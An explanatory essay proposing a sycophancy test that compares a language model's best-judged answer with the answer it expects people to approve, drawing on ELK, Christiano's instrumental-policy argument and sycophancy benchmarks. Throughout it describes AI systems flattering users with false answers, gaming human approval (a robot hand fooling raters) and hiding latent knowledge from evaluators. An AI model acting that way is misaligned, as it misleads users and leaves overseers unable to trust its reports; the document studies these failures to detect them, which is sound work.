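# Comparing the answer a model expects people to approve with the answer it judges best, as a test for sycophancy

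## What is the proposed signal, and what would it show?

A language model is sycophantic when it tends to favour what a person believes or wants to hear over what its own knowledge and the evidence support. *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how chatbots sometimes say what they infer the user wants to hear. One proposed test is to get two answers from the model, the one it judges most likely to be correct and the one it expects people to approve, and see which one it gives the user when they differ.

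*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to their paper is surely clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths, then suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' objections. Another agrees that the advisor is too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. Only the second reply is sycophantic under Li et al.'s definition, although neither makes a factual claim that someone could look up and find false.

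Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026.

### How a model could learn what people approve of

Most chatbots' answers are partly shaped by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers train a second network, the reward model (or preference model), to predict those picks. It gives every answer a score r, and in the usual formulation the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). This chance is 50% when the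 scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, which favours true answers only to the extent that raters recognise and reward the truth.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts an early warning from OpenAI, where researchers used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched from one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and won their approval. The system had no explicit awareness of a human evaluator. Training on approval can therefore shape a system's behaviour even if the system never predicts approval, and a language model could in principle pick up a habit of agreeing in the same way. If a tester asked such a model what people would approve, it might give a sensible prediction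 that plays no part in how it normally answers.

Besides asking a model for its estimates, a tester can look for them in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations h by computing v·h + b, where v is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama models to predict scores for what the user seems to want, such as emotional support or objective information. On the larger Llama model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

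Researchers can also use the direction v for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes and observing what changes. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened directions such as the one for emotional support, replies generally became more validating. They caution that a direction may capture correlated features of the wording rather than a distinct internal assumption. This caution also applies to any probe for truth or approval.

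### What counts as sycophancy

Li and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. First, the user gives a cue by expressing a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves, openly or by implication. Second, the reply shifts towards that cue. Third, the shift reduces the reply's epistemic integrity, by which they mean grounding in evidence, honest uncertainty and a willingness to correct. A reply that changes because the user brought good new evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it counts as ordinary updating.

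Three annotators applied the rule to 48 items. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had given a cue at all, which sounds like the easiest of the judgements. The pilot was small, but it gives some reason to build test items in which the user states a view outright.

If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells a user so, its mistake comes from ignorance rather than sycophancy, whatever the user thinks. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts a response as sycophantic only if the model demonstrably knows the answer under a neutral prompt. The paper also separates politeness from sycophancy. If a model calls a question truly insightful and then correctly agrees that 18 − 12 = 6, its agreement is genuine even though it comes with praise.

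Deception is harder to separate from sycophancy because definitions of deception vary. Park and colleagues define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth, and they do not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. Under this broad definition, they count sycophancy as a kind of deception, though they grant that a sycophantic system may not "know" that it is producing falsehoods. The proposed test bears on whether it does. A model that tells the user "Sydney" while assigning 97% probability to Canberra misleads in a stronger sense than a model that says "Sydney" after the user has shifted its own estimate.

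### The Sydney example

Suppose a user thinks Sydney is Australia's capital and asks the model to confirm it. The tester records the model's answer. In separate conversations, the tester then asks the model how likely each candidate answer is to be correct and how likely this user is to approve of it.

| Candidate answer | Credence that it is correct | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.97 | 0.55 |
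| Sydney | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The credences cannot add up to more than one, since Australia has only one capital, and the remaining 0.01 covers Melbourne and other answers. The approvals are separate yes-or-no forecasts and can add up to more than one, since a user might well approve of either answer. The question is a divergent item because Canberra is the best answer but Sydney has the highest predicted approval.

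The conversations have to be separate because the questions can change the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that having a model first spell out its assumptions about the user can make its next response more sycophantic. The tester also has to specify who the rater is. If the rater were a geography teacher, Canberra would probably come first in both columns. The tester could reasonably choose this user at this moment or the kind of rater who supplied the training data, and the two choices could give different numbers.

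The split between the columns resembles a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts. They distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer. The test has the practical advantage of needing no answer key. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that earlier methods compared a reply with both the user's belief and the truth, so they worked only for questions with a clear answer. This test uses the model's own credence instead of a key, so a tester could in principle use questions that no human can yet answer. But the tester still needs a list of candidate answers, and a request for advice about a quarrel with a friend rarely includes one.

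### Four things that can happen

On most questions, the best answer will presumably also be the one people most approve of, so the test can't show whether the model is sycophantic. A model that optimized only for approval and one that optimized only for accuracy would both tell a geography teacher that Australia's capital is Canberra.

If the two answers differ and the model gives Canberra, it has given the answer it judges correct even though the other answer's predicted approval was 0.25 higher. That is evidence against sycophancy, at least for this kind of question and this much pressure.

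If the two answers differ and the model gives Sydney, it has given an answer that it expects the user to like but to which it assigns a 2% chance of being right. The test is meant to detect this pattern. A single instance is weak evidence, because models generate text partly at random and sometimes make mistakes.

The model may also give neither answer, or evade, as in "Many people think of Sydney as Australia's leading city." This is true and the user would probably welcome it, but it doesn't correct their mistake. Testers need to count such replies separately, because otherwise an intervention that only taught the model to hedge could appear to cure sycophancy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does something close to this by letting models answer yes, no or uncertain and tracking moves from correct to uncertain separately from moves to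 the user's wrong answer.

### Why the gap is no fault, and what the evidence would be

Any honest model that predicts people's reactions well will also predict that a user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will be less pleased with the answer "Canberra", so the difference between the columns is not itself a measure of sycophancy. A model that shows no difference may be poor at predicting how people react.

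There is evidence that people can rate a more accurate assistant lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to give one model four personas. Under repeated challenges on a benchmark of common misconceptions, the persona told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. People who worked with these assistants rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the ratings come from policy discussions and email writing, and the accuracy figures from a benchmark, so the study does not establish that people approved of particular wrong answers. The sycophantic personas also did not get significantly better ratings than the model without special instructions. Extra flattery may therefore gain little approval, and an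 honest model should predict that too.

The proposed signal is how much more often the model gives the approved answer when the user states a view than when the user doesn't. F is the share of divergent items with a stated view on which the model gives the answer with the highest predicted approval. F₀ is the share on which it gives that same answer when the question is asked with no view stated. The signal is F − F₀. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 200 divergent items, and the model gives the approved answer on 70 when the user states a view and on 12 in the control. Then F is 35%, F₀ is 6%, and the signal is 29 percentage points. In the Sydney example, the control has to count how often the model still answers Sydney, because without the user's remark the model would probably expect approval for Canberra.

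The subtraction removes slips, as well as questions on which the model's stated credence was misleading from the start. But the model may still have shifted because it took the user's opinion as evidence. When a user says "I think it's Sydney", the model has both a person to please and testimony about the answer. *BASIL* (2025) accounts for this by adding a control in which an unspecified third party holds the opinion. If the model shifts as much toward the third party's opinion as toward the user's, a wish to please the user explains little of the shift.

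A tester could also measure the gaps in expected approval and in credence. If approval drives the answer, then among questions with similar credence gaps, the model should more often choose the answer it expects people to approve over the one it judges best as the approval to be gained grows. Near-ties, such as credences of 0.51 and 0.49, provide almost no evidence either way.

### What the test takes for granted

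The reading of F − F₀ as sycophancy rests on four assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. The model can predict approval. Cheng and colleagues compared models' scores for what a user is seeking with those of human annotators, and the largest models reached an AUROC of about 0.72, which is well above chance and well short of reliable. The models also seem to lean one way. On questions phrased to invite reassurance, 94% of people's judgements were that the asker wanted esteem or emotional support when the question went to another person, against 58% when it went to an AI, yet the models gave such prompts high scores for validation-seeking. For the test this does less damage than one might think. A model that wrongly expects users to want flattery, and flatters them, is still acting on its expectation. What the test needs is that the stated forecast matches whatever forecast is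 at work inside the model, and agreement with human annotators does not settle that.

2. A tester can obtain the model's best answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is encouraging here. It infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many different responses, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability recovers. For the best models the figure is over 90%. For weak models a stated probability is a much poorer summary, so a test built on credences suits strong models better.

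3. The best answer survives the pressure. If the user's remark changes the model's own estimate, the two columns line up and the test yields nothing just where a user has been misled. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a stated opinion enters the model's processing early and biases how it then retrieves the answer. Mere pushback ("Are you sure?") works through different components, which suppress the original correct answer. The model may therefore be more likely to have a separate best answer left to report after pushback than after a stated opinion, though that is an inference from the mechanism and nobody has tested it with credences.

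4. Approval is what moves the given answer. This looks like the weakest of the four. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a user's false belief. In one condition the model was to expect the user to see its reply; in the other, only a private grader would. The false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both.

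Behavioural evidence also suggests that social pressure can change the answer a model judges best, as well as the one it gives. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten AI agents in a chatroom, with three arguing for a false answer, and privately asked each of the others for its answer after every round. Once they had seen the false claim, these other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns and endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Agents that still gave the true answer in private endorsed the false one publicly in 2.3% of their turns. The test looks for models that know the truth but say the popular thing, and that pattern was rare in this experiment. The pressure came from peers, and no one was offering approval, so the proportions may not apply to a chatbot and its user.

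The obvious fix is to measure the model's credences twice, once in a fresh conversation and once after the user has spoken. If Canberra falls from 0.97 to 0.70 while Sydney rises from 0.02 to 0.28 (invented numbers), Canberra is still the model's best answer, but its log-odds lead over Sydney has shrunk from about 3.9, or ln(0.97/0.02), to about 0.9, or ln(0.70/0.28). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) calculates a quantity of this form from a model's answer probabilities. It calls the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one the "gap" and the loss of lead the "push". That gap is the difference between two answers on one scale and does not involve predicted approval.

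The result from Shapira and colleagues suggests how the test could mislead about whether approval is the cause. The user's claim makes Sydney the pleasing answer, but it also puts "Sydney" into the context as something a source has asserted. A model that gives too much weight to assertions would keep choosing the answer it expects the user to approve, even if approval had no influence on its choice. Consistent with this, the models followed the same false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They followed the user somewhat more than a neutral third party, so there may also be an effect specific to users. The private-grader comparison cannot fully rule out an influence of approval, because both conditions told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any such influence from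 the start.

### Has anyone run it?

Searches of preprints and the wider web up to November 2026 found no study that obtains both a model's credence in each candidate answer and its prediction of how much people would approve of that answer, then compares the two with the answer the user gets.

Several studies carry out part of this comparison. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's expressed credence in a claim shifts with the stance implied in the user's prompt. It covered 18 models. Among the current flagships, Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, had a conversational score close to zero, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest at +28. Huang and colleagues pair a private answer with a public one and tabulate the combinations, but they don't include a prediction of how people will receive the answers. *Steering vectors can help LLM judges* uses steering to draw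 out a more honest alternative to a model's reply, so that a judge can compare the two.

There is less research on predicting approval. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that no study in their sample explicitly measured how people perceive the replies, although the word implies an attempt to gain favour. Cheng and colleagues come closest to a prediction of approval by having a model score its assumptions from 0 to 1, such as how far the user is seeking validation or how far the user is right. Those scores describe the user and the prompt as a whole, so they do not predict how the user would react to "Canberra" compared with "Sydney". When the same researchers steered models along these assumptions, the effects were weak and noisy on factual questions, where a credence is easiest to state.

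## Why might a model hold one answer as true and another as what people would approve?

The test depends on a model holding two answers at once. A capable model can be expected to do so, because predicting human writing well requires learning both facts, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital, and what people are like, including what they get wrong. Which knowledge the model uses to answer a question depends on its training. In 2021 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, argued that training may well favour the knowledge about people.

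### Two ways to fit the same answers

Christiano imagined a model that receives a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People answer the same kind of question about past footage, and the model learns from their answers.

A model can fit those answers in two ways. A model with the *intended policy* works out what is happening and translates that into words. One with the *instrumental policy* also works out what is happening, but then gives the answer it predicts the people who wrote the training answers would give. Suppose the model can foresee that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, in a way that no one watching the video would notice. When asked, it mentions the blackmail if it has the intended policy, but answers that nothing is wrong if it has the instrumental policy.

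Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, it may be simpler. Both policies need the same picture of the world, and a good picture already includes the people who write the answers. The instrumental policy only has to locate that small part of the picture, while the intended policy needs rules for translating any part of it into natural language. Second, people make mistakes. When a training answer is wrong, the instrumental policy reproduces the error and the intended policy doesn't, so the instrumental policy fits the data better. With enough data, even a small advantage in fit determines which policy training produces.

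The same argument applies to chatbots, although they learn from comparisons between answers as well as from written answers. For a model trained with RLHF, the instrumental policy is to give whichever answer the rater would pick. This causes trouble even if the raters don't want flattery, as long as they make honest errors that the model can predict.

The argument from simplicity is less secure than the one from mistakes. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, Hubinger (2021) thought it very plausible that a world model containing people already holds so much information about language that an honest translator could reuse it and add little complexity. But he described two ways this could fail. The model might represent people at the level of neurons, which would make information about language hard to extract. Or it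 might represent how people reason in words, including their mistakes, and a translator that reused this representation would copy the mistakes too. The second possibility seems worryingly close to how a language model works, since it learns language from people who are often wrong.

### Two heads on one world model

Christiano's remedy was to train the model to give both answers. One network would represent what is happening, and two output stages, or heads, would use that representation. The instrumental head would predict the human's answer, and the intended head would give the real one. The proposed test uses a similar pair of answers, but gets them by prompting the model rather than by training it to produce them.

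The difficulty is stopping both heads from learning the simpler policy. To argue that this might be possible, he counts the bits needed to describe each model. He assumes that training favors models with short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a model's prior probability. Let the world model take N bits (he suggested a trillion), the intended head 10,000 and the instrumental head 1,000. A model with only the instrumental head then takes N + 1,000 bits and a model with only the intended head takes N + 10,000, which makes the intended one less probable by a factor of 2^9000. A model with both heads takes N + 11,000 bits, so it is even less probable.

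So Christiano proposed choosing the model in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and about half of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. Nearly every random account of human behaviour would break the agreement, because the imaginary people in it would use words wrongly. If a random account of people is as likely to get language right as a random intended head is, only about one account in 2^10000 passes. The condition therefore saves 10,000 bits in the second stage, and the total is

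(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

That equals the complexity of the purely instrumental model. Roughly, what words mean and how people use them are largely the same information, and this scheme counts it only once.

But it only produces a tie, so Christiano added a second way of labelling the data to break it. In the *simple* process, a person on the scene answers the question. In the *complex* process, people use camera footage, answers from many witnesses and help from AI systems to catch some of the simple process's errors. The two heads still only have to agree on a small dataset where the simple answers are right. The first head must also fit a larger dataset, which includes some cases where the complex process has caught an error.

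A head can now learn any of three things: the real answer (10,000 bits), the simple process's answer (1,000 bits) or the complex process's answer (2,000 bits). A first head that predicts the simple process fails on the extra cases. These are the main combinations left:

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost above N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
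| Real answer | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Complex | Real answer | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 (assumed) | over 1,000 |

The option in the first row comes out best, and it has an honest head. This result depends heavily on the last row, where Christiano assumed that the two labelling processes agree so naturally on easy questions that requiring them to agree saves little. He thought the specifics of the proposal were unlikely to hold up.

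The scheme also needs training answers that are free of any error the model could recognise, because a wrong label does harm when the model can tell that the person will get the answer wrong and why. If a person overlooks a chair hidden behind a table and the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label is harmless. Christiano suggested having people compare two answers and using only the comparisons they are confident in. That helps with hard questions, but a rater who confidently prefers a false but agreeable answer would still push the model towards the instrumental policy.

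### Where the bit count breaks down

Hubinger found several ways for a dishonest model to get the same reduction in complexity. The two-stage scheme in effect lets a model impose a condition on its own unfinished half and counts only the complexity of stating that condition. The condition can be that an honest head and an instrumental one agree, but other conditions also work. A model could keep the instrumental policy and require its world model to be logically consistent. It could also require that one part of each training input be predictable from another part, which would determine most of the world model and leave little or no further reduction to be gained from the honest head. Hubinger considered this probably the most fatal problem for the original proposal.

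His attempted repair was to check for agreement on all possible inputs rather than on the training data. People would not understand many of these inputs, so the heads should have to agree only where a person could understand the question. But the condition can then be satisfied by filling in an imaginary human who understands nothing, and the discount disappears. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the repaired version. He still saw a possible way out in requiring agreement on a set of basic facts that could be specified without a model of a human.

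One reader raised a different objection in the comments on Hubinger's post. A question like "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many true answers, and picking a good one takes some knowledge of what people value, so even an honest model would have to predict people. Christiano replied that such choices could mostly be handled on top of a basic ability to report what the model believes. Either way, this is a reason to run the proposed test on closed questions, because on open ones a model can take the asker's wishes into account without being sycophantic.

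### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. A predictor takes a plan of action and forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and the AI carries out plans whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some plans could look good because a screen in front of the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that the footage will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The paper calls this latent knowledge, meaning information that the model holds but doesn't report.

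To find out where the diamond is, the developers attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either the direct translator or the human simulator mentioned earlier. The direct translator looks for the diamond in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator searches those points and converts the result into "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses only the plan and the forecast footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

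| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases reliably, and the two reporters give identical answers on them. Both reporters therefore have the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), so the feedback doesn't favour either one. Adding the third case with a deceived person's label would make training favour the human simulator, since the label would match its answer.

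Better-informed labels help up to a point. Suppose the person who supplies the labels also operates the vault and tries to fool other people. The operator exploits one of a hundred known software flaws, and an observer who checks for three others sees nothing wrong. Given the operator's labels, a reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong in training. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws gets it right, and it will still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Similarly, in the proposed test, if the tester replaces the user with a geography teacher as the rater, the model has a better-informed person to predict but may still be predicting what a person would say.

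Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters for being complicated or slow, hoping that simulating a person takes more work than looking up a fact. This depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents everything as atoms, translating its state into a statement about a diamond could take more work than simulating a person.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, gave out $274,000, including 32 main prizes, and had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a human simulator could also vary its answers by using that state to choose at random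 among stories a person would find believable.

Another family of proposals is closer to the test, since it would look for similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator so scrambled that the similarity can't be found. ARC wanted methods that work in the worst case, so its counterexamples show that a method could fail but give little evidence of how often it would. Such scrambling may never occur in an ordinary chatbot.

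### What the 2026 theorems prove

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with separate kinds of node for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact before deciding. All other facts are latent for that agent.

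In their weather example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the model can make a reasonable guess about it. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so they can't directly reward the model for guessing correctly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

The agent also has its own model of the world, A, which may differ from the true one. When the agent has observed o and the question is about Y, the answer y is *honest* if

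Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

and it is *truthful* if Y really equals y. The honest answer is thus what the proposed test calls the best answer. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest even on the occasion when they mislead him. So is a referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen took bribes and overrules a correct call. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to determine the answer.

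Correct feedback can encourage honesty even when the agent is uncertain. If a true answer earns a reward of 1 and a false one earns 0, the expected reward for an answer equals the probability the agent assigns to it, so the agent does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model thinks some code has an 80% chance of containing a bug. Saying "buggy" earns 0.8 on average and saying "correct" earns 0.2. If the checker gets a random 10% of cases wrong, "buggy" still earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. But if the checker is an engineer who tends to miss this kind of bug, and the model thinks there is a 90% chance the engineer will pass the code, then "buggy" earns 0.1 and "correct" earns 0.9.

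The first theorem about failure covers cases like the engineer's. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest, because it gives the answer the evaluator will think is right. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. It generalizes the human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no errors during training but would err in some situation outside it. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favour the same behaviour throughout training, and favour different behaviour only later. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

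The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty from methods that select agents only by their behaviour. It doesn't show how likely the simulator is to emerge, and it doesn't cover methods that favour the honest agent on other grounds, such as a penalty based on its internal workings. Real training does favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. But Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent, so a bias towards honesty provides no certainty unless someone has established that it exists. The theorem also doesn't answer Christiano's question of which policy is easier to learn, which is still the practical question.

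Several lines of work look for a reason to prefer the honest agent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the evaluator's reliability to the model during training and later asks for answers fit for an ideal evaluator. The researcher Collin Burns has conjectured that a model contains only a few truth-like features, which would make its own view easier to find. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes changing the data to record "source S asserted X" separately from X itself, and treating the truth of X as a hidden variable that helps explain who said what. A user's remark that Sydney is the capital of Australia would then be an event to explain, separate from the question of which city is the capital. One fact can explain what many sources say, which should favour finding the fact over imitating the speakers.

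### When the "best answer" is itself a prediction

Training has also shaped how the model replies when the proposed test asks for its best answer. A model with the instrumental policy would give whatever people would accept as its best answer. Christiano and colleagues warned that it could become increasingly unclear whether language models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

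How much this matters depends on whom the model is predicting. In the Sydney example the user is mistaken, but the raters behind the training data would probably know the capital or look it up. Even a purely instrumental model would give Canberra a credence of 0.97, because those raters would accept that answer. It would still predict that this user prefers Sydney. The two answers differ, so the test works, although the stated credence reflects the raters' knowledge rather than the model's own view.

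Now suppose a user asks whether a long proof is valid, and the proof contains an error that neither the user nor the raters could find. The model's internal state registers the error, but an instrumental model still reports a credence of 0.95 in "valid". It predicts approval of 0.90 for "valid" and 0.30 for "flawed" (these numbers are also invented). "Valid" ranks first on both measures, so the item isn't divergent and doesn't count toward F − F₀. The test wouldn't flag the model, even though it gives the answer people would accept and that answer contradicts its own information. A stated best answer therefore deserves the least trust on questions that no human can answer.

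Looking for the error in the model's activations would not by itself show what the model believes. As *Two challenges for ELK* points out, a model's beliefs are hard to tell apart from its other representations. An internal signal for "flawed" might be the model's own judgment or its prediction of what a strict reviewer would write.

A tester can catch some of these cases by planting errors that raters usually miss and checking whether the model names them when asked for its best answer. If the model doesn't name an error, the tester still has to show that the model detected it, for instance by finding that the model avoids a proof's faulty step when using the proof for something else. This is a smaller version of the vault operator's method and has the same limit, because it covers only errors that somebody knows how to plant.

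## What do existing sycophancy tests measure, and what do they miss?

Most sycophancy tests put pressure on a model and count how often its answer moves towards the user's view. They don't ask the model for its best answer or for a prediction of what the user will approve. The main designs differ in the kind of pressure and in the baseline they use.

| Design | What the user does | What counts as sycophantic | Baseline |
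|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Adds "I think the answer is B" to a question | Choosing B more often | The same question without the opinion |
| Challenge | Disputes the model's answer | Changing the answer | The model's first answer |
| Repeated pushback | Keeps disagreeing for several turns | Abandoning a position | The position the model should hold |
| Open-ended advice | Describes a personal problem | Affirming the user more than people do | Human replies to the same problem |

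### Adding an opinion to the question

In the first design, a tester asks the same questions twice, once plainly and once with a user's wrong opinion attached, and counts the drop in accuracy as sycophancy. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied this test to Mistral 7B, a small open model, using multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 75% to 41%.

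Further controls showed that sycophancy explained only part of the 34-point drop. The unfinished sentence "I think the answer is", which names no option, caused a drop of about 1 point. Mentioning an option in an irrelevant setting, such as a shop called "Answer A", caused a drop of 19 points, of which 7 came from the extra text alone. Repeating the option's name therefore accounts for 12 points, which leaves about 22 of the original 34 for sycophancy. This calculation assumes that the effects add together, and it covers one small model, so the split may not carry over to others. But the results show that this design needs a control that repeats the option without anyone endorsing it.

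### Challenging an answer

In a challenge test, the model answers first and the user then objects. Sharma and colleagues used this design in an influential 2023 study. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites another early experiment, in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models with objections of increasing strength. It put 500 algebra and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a GPT-4o grader compared each reply with a reference answer. The user then argued for a wrong answer if the model was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The mildest rebuttal only told the model it was wrong. Stronger ones added a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation and abstract.

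Fanous and colleagues counted any change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophantic, and found such changes in 58.19% of cases. In 43.52% of cases a wrong answer became right, which they call *progressive* sycophancy, and in 14.66% a right answer became wrong, which they call *regressive*. Gemini had the highest overall rate of the three models (62.47%) but the lowest regressive rate (9.25%), so its ranking depends on which changes matter. The regressive rate is also hard to compare across models, because its denominator includes cases where the first answer was already wrong and couldn't get worse. Progressive changes can still reflect sycophancy, because a model that adopts whatever the user says will improve whenever the user is right.

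Newer models seem to give way less on such questions. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on 400 questions with GPT-5.6-Luna. For the strongest rebuttal, the original grader, GPT-4o, counted 93 changes (23%). A newer grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, counted only 40 (10%) in the same replies, 21 of them improvements and 19 losses. The 10% isn't directly comparable with the original 58%, which pools all four rebuttal strengths and includes objections made before the model had answered. But the gap between the two graders suggests that some of the 58% may also have been grading error.

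A model that resists a challenge may still give way to a stated opinion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the verdicts of eleven commercial models on 240 short moral stories, with and without a line of pressure from the user. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the pressure. A mild challenge that named no verdict added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite verdict added 13 points and the mild challenge added 22. Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the effects of the two kinds of pressure was −0.01. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that opinions and challenges work through different components of a model. It also means that F − F₀, which uses stated views, would be a poor guide to how a model reacts to "Are you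 sure?".

### Pushing back for several turns

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tests models under five turns of pressure from a user. In its debates, the tester assigns the model a position and the user repeats the same disagreement without giving reasons. In two other settings, the user asks a question that assumes a stereotype or a false claim, then defends the assumption with, for example, personal experience or supposed evidence. *Turn of Flip* is the average turn at which the model first departs from the expected position, and *Number of Flip* is how often it changes sides.

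GPT-4o had a Turn of Flip of 4.67 in debates, close to the maximum of 5, but only 1.23 on stereotypes. The debate score doesn't show whether a model abandoned something it believed, because the tester chose the model's position. A model that judged the other side to be right would score lower for saying so.

Pulipaka and colleagues report more recent figures from a benchmark in which a simulated user seeks help or advice over ten turns (five messages and five replies) and adapts to what the model says. Another model judges the conversation. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27%. About two thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that removing or repairing a single clause would have fixed the reply. Nearly all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed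 them. These rates don't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, where a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one.

### Advice with no correct answer

Requests for advice about a quarrel usually have no reference answer, so *ELEPHANT* compares a model's replies with human ones. An automated scorer decides whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, and accepts the user's framing of the problem. The score on each feature is the model's rate minus the human rate. On 3,027 requests for advice, eleven models validated the user 72% of the time on average, against 22% for people. They avoided clear guidance 84% of the time, against 21%, and accepted the framing 88% of the time, against 60%.

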